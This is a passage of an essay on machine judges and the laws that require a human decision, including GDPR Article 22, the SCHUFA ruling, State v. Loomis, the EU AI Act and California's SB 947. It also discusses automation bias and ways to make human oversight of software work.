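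The philosopher Annette Zimmermann and her co-author start from this last problem. They argue that in a structurally unjust society, algorithms have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar, and that only people can deliberate about that. Suppose two men have each missed a court date, one because he overslept and the other because his neighbourhood has lost its only bus route. Whether their cases are similar is partly a moral question. People can discuss it, though they probably seldom do so in a hearing of a few minutes.

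The strongest part of the claim to individual justice is answerability. A defendant can ask a judge for her reasons and tell her what she has missed, and the judge may change her mind or have to defend her decision on appeal. Smuha points out that nobody can argue with a coded rule by explaining that it doesn't fit the situation. But answerability doesn't require a person to make every decision. A welfare office could have software approve routine claims and employ officials with enough time and authority to hear anyone who objects. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right that people now claim, so it is unclear whether such an arrangement would satisfy it.

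### What language models change

Meehl, Polanyi and Hart wrote when computers needed either explicit rules or a table of facts. A large language model accepts ordinary writing as input and is not built from definitions.

Lucy explains an early step towards this. Software assigns each word a list of numbers according to which other words appear near it in a huge collection of texts. A Google system called Word2Vec did this for 700,000 words, with 300 numbers for each. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a programmer doesn't have to define "vehicle". Lucy also describes networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Most of today's language models use a newer design, the transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another, but they too learn from text.

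Language models considerably weaken the broken-leg argument. If the doctor's message is in the file, the model can use it without anyone adding a question to a form, because it has learned from many texts about people whose injuries kept them at home. Language models also address part of the complaint that databases destroy narrative, because they can read a written report that explains why a man took his employer's van.

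But the model still depends on what someone wrote in the report. If the police officer never asked why the man took the van, the model has no more information than the form contained. Polanyi's problem also remains in a milder form, since texts contain only what people managed to put into words. Models that accept sound and video could use some of what the texts leave out, if courts were willing to record it.

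A language model handles vague terms much more flexibly than a list does. When asked about the toy car, it can give sensible arguments for both answers and then choose one. But its choice can depend on how someone words the question, and no legislature has given it the authority to choose.

Language models make the problem of conflicting aims worse. In the formula for the two thieves, anyone can look up $w$. When a language model reads both files and proposes two sentences, there is no such number to look up. It may generate an explanation that the younger man's age carried some weight, but that explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the result. Bagaric and Wolf's best argument for computers, that they could weigh aims openly, therefore doesn't apply to language models, the software that is best at reading case files.

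We do not yet know how well language models would decide real cases. When researchers tried one in place of the Dane County judge, it did worse than she did, but a single test against one judge is weak evidence, and newer models may do better.

### A perfect imitation of a judge

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should evaluate a model acting as a judge by the opinions it writes. If those opinions persuade expert readers as well as human judges' opinions do, he saw no good reason to reject the model because of how it works.

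Afrouzi disagrees in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He imagines a Martian who can predict the position of every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" that can predict every future text from patterns in earlier ones. Both can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. People appoint them as judges, and one rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings.

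When Tom asks why, the Martian can only reply that, given the arrangement of particles, the court's printer would have printed the same ruling if humans had been judging. The monster can only describe the patterns of characters in other texts. Neither has told Tom why he *should* pay. A human judge could give that sort of answer too, by saying she was harsh because she had missed lunch, and Tom could reasonably dismiss it and keep his money. Afrouzi requires only that the judge's real reasons be an attempt to justify the ruling, not that they be good ones.

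He has no such objection to a monster that replaces an economist's daily market forecasts, because a forecast doesn't need a justification of this kind. By the same reasoning, his argument doesn't apply to risk scores, which only predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested. It applies once a computer decides what to do with the defendant.

The obvious weakness is that the monster predicts the whole text of the ruling, including the reasons the judge would give. Tom could read those reasons and dispute them, and an appeal court could examine them without knowing where they came from. Afrouzi can answer that these reasons did not lead the monster to its ruling. But that may also be true of human judges, if they decide first and then cite a risk score. Many American judges have clerks who draft their opinions. People accept a draft as the judge's own because she has read it, agrees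 with it and could have refused to sign it.

Lucy objects more generally that supporters of what he calls "technological evangelism" assume a certainty and determinacy that law doesn't have in hard cases, where judges have to exercise judgment. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo described their ideal in 1921. He imagined a code "at once so flexible and so minute" that it supplied the right rule for every conceivable situation, and he regretted that nobody had the foresight to write it. Lucy concludes that machine judges would replace adjudication as we know it rather than improve it. Someone like Marvin Frankel, who found his fellow judges' sentencing powers intolerable, might accept that conclusion and still want machine judges.

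A judge could adopt a computer's draft as she does a clerk's. Her signature would mean something only if she understood the reasons and would have rejected bad ones. We shouldn't assume this, given the dermatologists who dropped correct answers for a language model's wrong ones.

Morison and Harkens (2019) regard judging as a social activity that software may never fully reproduce. But they also warn that having a judge work with software doesn't avoid all the problems of full automation, because some remain once judges start to think about cases in the software's terms. Courts already combine judges and software. According to Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, AI has so far served the American legal system mainly as an aid.

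## Laws that require a human decision

Legislators and courts have mostly responded to the use of software in decisions by requiring that a person make the final decision, or at least be able to change it. This requirement protects discretion fairly well, but professional judgment is harder to protect by law.

### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

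Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a national law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A human might therefore become involved only after an automated refusal, and only if the person refused asks.

The word "solely" weakens the prohibition, because an organisation could try to escape it by paying someone to click "confirm". In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court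 found that the company hadn't shown their role was more than symbolic.

### When a score counts as a decision

A bank in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't have explained the score, because lenders generally don't have the factors or weights.

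The CJEU closed this gap in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score. The calculation was fully automatic, so it didn't matter whether someone at the bank later looked at the application. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

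Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a fact supplied by the German court, that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a score was too low. This is an adherence rate for one kind of advice, and it doesn't show how much the score influenced the decisions. A loan officer who saw the same unpaid bills might have refused nearly all of these people without a score. The Court had no estimate of $a_0$, the rate of agreement without the advice, and didn't ask for one.

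This may not matter much for the applicant. If the Court wrongly classifies a score as a decision, SCHUFA has to explain more and find a legal basis for its work, which is a smaller harm than leaving her with nobody to ask. But the ruling sets no percentage, so it's hard to say how often a bank would have to lend to people with low scores before the score stopped counting as a decision. The Court's worry about splitting the work also arose from a case with two companies, so it's less clear what follows when one public body both calculates the score and makes the decision, as the Polish job centres did.

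### Five warnings in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis objected to the same kind of secrecy in an American court. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a secret formula and that the score described a group of people rather than him.

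In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they have to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the maker keeps the calculation secret;
- the score rests on data about groups and can't pick out a particular high-risk individual;
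- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population;
- some studies suggest that it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation services after sentencing.

It isn't obvious what a judge should do with these warnings. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, the judge could treat the score as a 7, ignore it, or use it unchanged because the studies only raise questions. The warnings give the judge a reason to doubt every score equally, but they don't help identify which scores are wrong.

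The requirement for independent reasons is easy to meet, because a judge who has just read a criminal file can always cite the seriousness of the crime. Loomis's trial judge later said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without it. He may be right, but this is his own estimate of $a_0$, made after the fact, and he had more reason than anyone to believe it.

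### A bias named in a statute

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse a result, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. High-risk systems include many of those used in policing, courts, welfare and employment.

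The AI Act requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) write that, as far as they know, this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but they argue that it puts the duty on the wrong party. Workload, training and accountability also cause automation bias, and the organisation that uses the system controls those. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but the awareness duty doesn't apply to it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will just include a notice saying that automation bias exists.

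They also think the duty will be hard to enforce. One wrongly accepted recommendation can't show that an overseer is biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. A cautious supplier might also design its product to encourage too many corrections, for instance by displaying doubts about every result, and people would then reject good advice as well as bad.

Article 14 prescribes a specific check in only one situation. When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of the face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities where the law treats it as disproportionate.

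The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as policing and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using an old system unchanged indefinitely. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030.

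Some of the tools in this debate may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This may include the Polish ministry's tool, because officials decided by discussion how many points it would assign.

### Corroboration in California

In 2026, California's legislature passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 947, for employees whom software recommends disciplining or firing. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). The new bill became law on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, and covers both public and private employers.

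Under the text published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision, and can ask for a description of the data about them.

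The final law's weak point is that the reviewer can corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. An earlier draft required an "independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Suppose a warehouse system flags a man for scanning too few parcels. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees few parcels and confirms the decision. She would have had to ask him or his supervisor to find out that his scanner had been broken for a week. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews, but the law only lists these as things the reviewer may use.

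The law is stronger on proof, because once an employee shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages.

### One minute per case

A hypothetical official receives a score and a recommendation for each case, looks at the screen for a minute and clicks "confirm". She can reject any recommendation, but she rejected none of the 5,000 she received last year. The table shows how each rule would probably classify her work, with her job changed to fit rules that cover only judges or employers.

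| Rule | Is it a human decision? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Yes | A person took the last step |
| Article 22, as regulators read it | Probably not | Whether her review is more than a token gesture |
| The SCHUFA ruling | No, if another company supplied the score | How strongly she draws on the score |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The rule doesn't classify decisions | Whether the supplier enabled her to oversee the system |
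| *State v. Loomis*, if she is a judge | Probably yes | Whether she gives independent reasons |
| California's law, if she reviews dismissals | Probably yes | Whether she checked the output against some data |

The two American rules are the easiest for her to satisfy, because a minute is long enough to name two aggravating factors or glance at a scanner log. Her employer could also comply with the AI Act by buying a well-designed system and training her properly. If she still confirmed everything, that alone wouldn't show that the supplier had broken Article 14.

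A colleague of hers might read every file for twenty minutes, form his own view, and agree with the software each time. He exercises judgment, but he never departs from the score either, so the adherence figures on which the SCHUFA ruling relied would look the same for both of them. A third official might confirm nine cases in ten without reading them and reject every tenth to look independent. His departures might persuade a court that he exercises judgment, although they only add noise. To tell the three apart, a court would need to know what each of them thought before seeing the score, and none of these rules requires anyone to record that.

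### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on loans and pretrial release with Yiling Chen, thinks the problem isn't only how the laws are drafted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and telling them to be careful doesn't reliably help. Sele and Chugunova's finding that people intervened less on the least accurate recommendations fits his conclusion well.

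He then argues that the policies do harm. A promise of human oversight makes a tool look safe enough to adopt even when it is too inaccurate or too crude to decide alone. In *Loomis*, for example, the court accepted a secret formula at sentencing largely because the judge remained free to disregard it. If something goes wrong, an agency that adopts such a tool can also blame the official who should have noticed.

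Before anyone uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to show that it suits the decision and that there is evidence people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and approve or reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the proposal as a move from human to institutional oversight.

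One reply to Green is that some people oversee software well. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and about a tenth of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm. Green can accept both findings, since he asks for evidence about the particular system and objects to policies that assume every overseer is like those call workers.

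Defenders of these laws can also argue that human decisions have value beyond catching errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that EU lawmakers may have chosen to keep decisions in human hands under the AI Act even if that meant accepting some human error. A defendant may want a judge who has to answer to him, even if she is no more accurate than the formula. This is a reasonable argument for requiring a human decision, but it doesn't justify giving that decision to an official who spends a minute on each case, because she couldn't answer for her decisions either.

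The charge that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to assess. It holds only if agencies would have dropped the systems without the rules, and they might instead have used them with no one checking. Institutional review can fail too. Pennsylvania held years of public hearings on its sentencing tool and ended up with one that judges ignored. Kentucky's legislature approved its cut-off in a public statute, but that gave nobody a way to catch a mistake about a particular defendant. Reviewing a system in advance and having a person decide each case address different problems, so there is a good case for doing both.

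### What would make oversight work

People who want to keep human oversight mostly propose ways to make it harder to fake. Laux and Ruschemeier list measures that courts, especially American ones, have tried or considered to counter racial and gender bias, such as slowing decisions down, simplifying the task and recording decisions so that patterns become visible.

Time is a reviewer's most obvious and most expensive need. Reviewing 400 cases a month takes less than seven hours at one minute each, but 67 hours at ten minutes each, which is more than a third of a full-time job. An agency that bought the software to save staff may not want to pay for that. Reviewers also need the authority to change the result. Spanish police officers cannot lower a VioGén score, however long they spend on a case.

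Records of departures would let a supervisor see that an official never disagrees with the advice, but they can also deter disagreement if officials have to explain only their departures. If officials recorded their own answers before seeing the score, as Agudo suggests, a court or a regulator could estimate $a_0$.

The most direct proposal is to plant errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of guns and bombs into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A benefits office could occasionally show an official a score based on someone else's criminal record, and stop the case before the mistake reached the claimant. If she normally catches half of such errors, the chance that she would miss ten in a row is

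$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

Ten planted cases would therefore be enough to expose someone who confirms every recommendation. The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind.

Planted errors have to be mistakes that everybody would recognise once they looked. They can't test whether a judge gives youth the right weight, because people disagree about what that weight is. Officials who expect such tests may also start rejecting sound advice to be safe, so a supervisor would need to count those rejections as well as the missed errors.

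### Little evidence that the duties work

There is very little evidence that these legal duties change how officials decide. No well-known study compares decisions before and after an organisation came under Article 22, or measures whether Wisconsin's warnings affected sentences. The AI Act's high-risk rules and California's law haven't started to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that effective safeguards will require more research on how people work with AI.

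The nearest evidence comes from laboratories. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told students in a simulated flying task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, while accountability for other parts of the task didn't help. If officials behave the same way, a duty to get decisions right would reduce these errors more than a duty to fill in a form. But the experiment is old, and its participants were students without a large caseload.

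The two trials of doctors using ChatGPT are more recent. The traffic-light warnings that improved doctors' diagnoses gave more specific help than a notice that automation bias exists, which is all some suppliers may offer under Article 14. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course on language models, so we can't tell from that trial whether such training helps.

California's start date of 1 July 2027 will allow a better test if employers keep the right records. Researchers could compare the share of workers flagged by software who lost their jobs before and after that date. If reviewers rarely clear anyone and the share hardly changes, the duty to corroborate has probably added little more than a formal sign-off. A fall in the share would be harder to interpret, because employers might have changed the software to flag more people, including many they never meant to dismiss.
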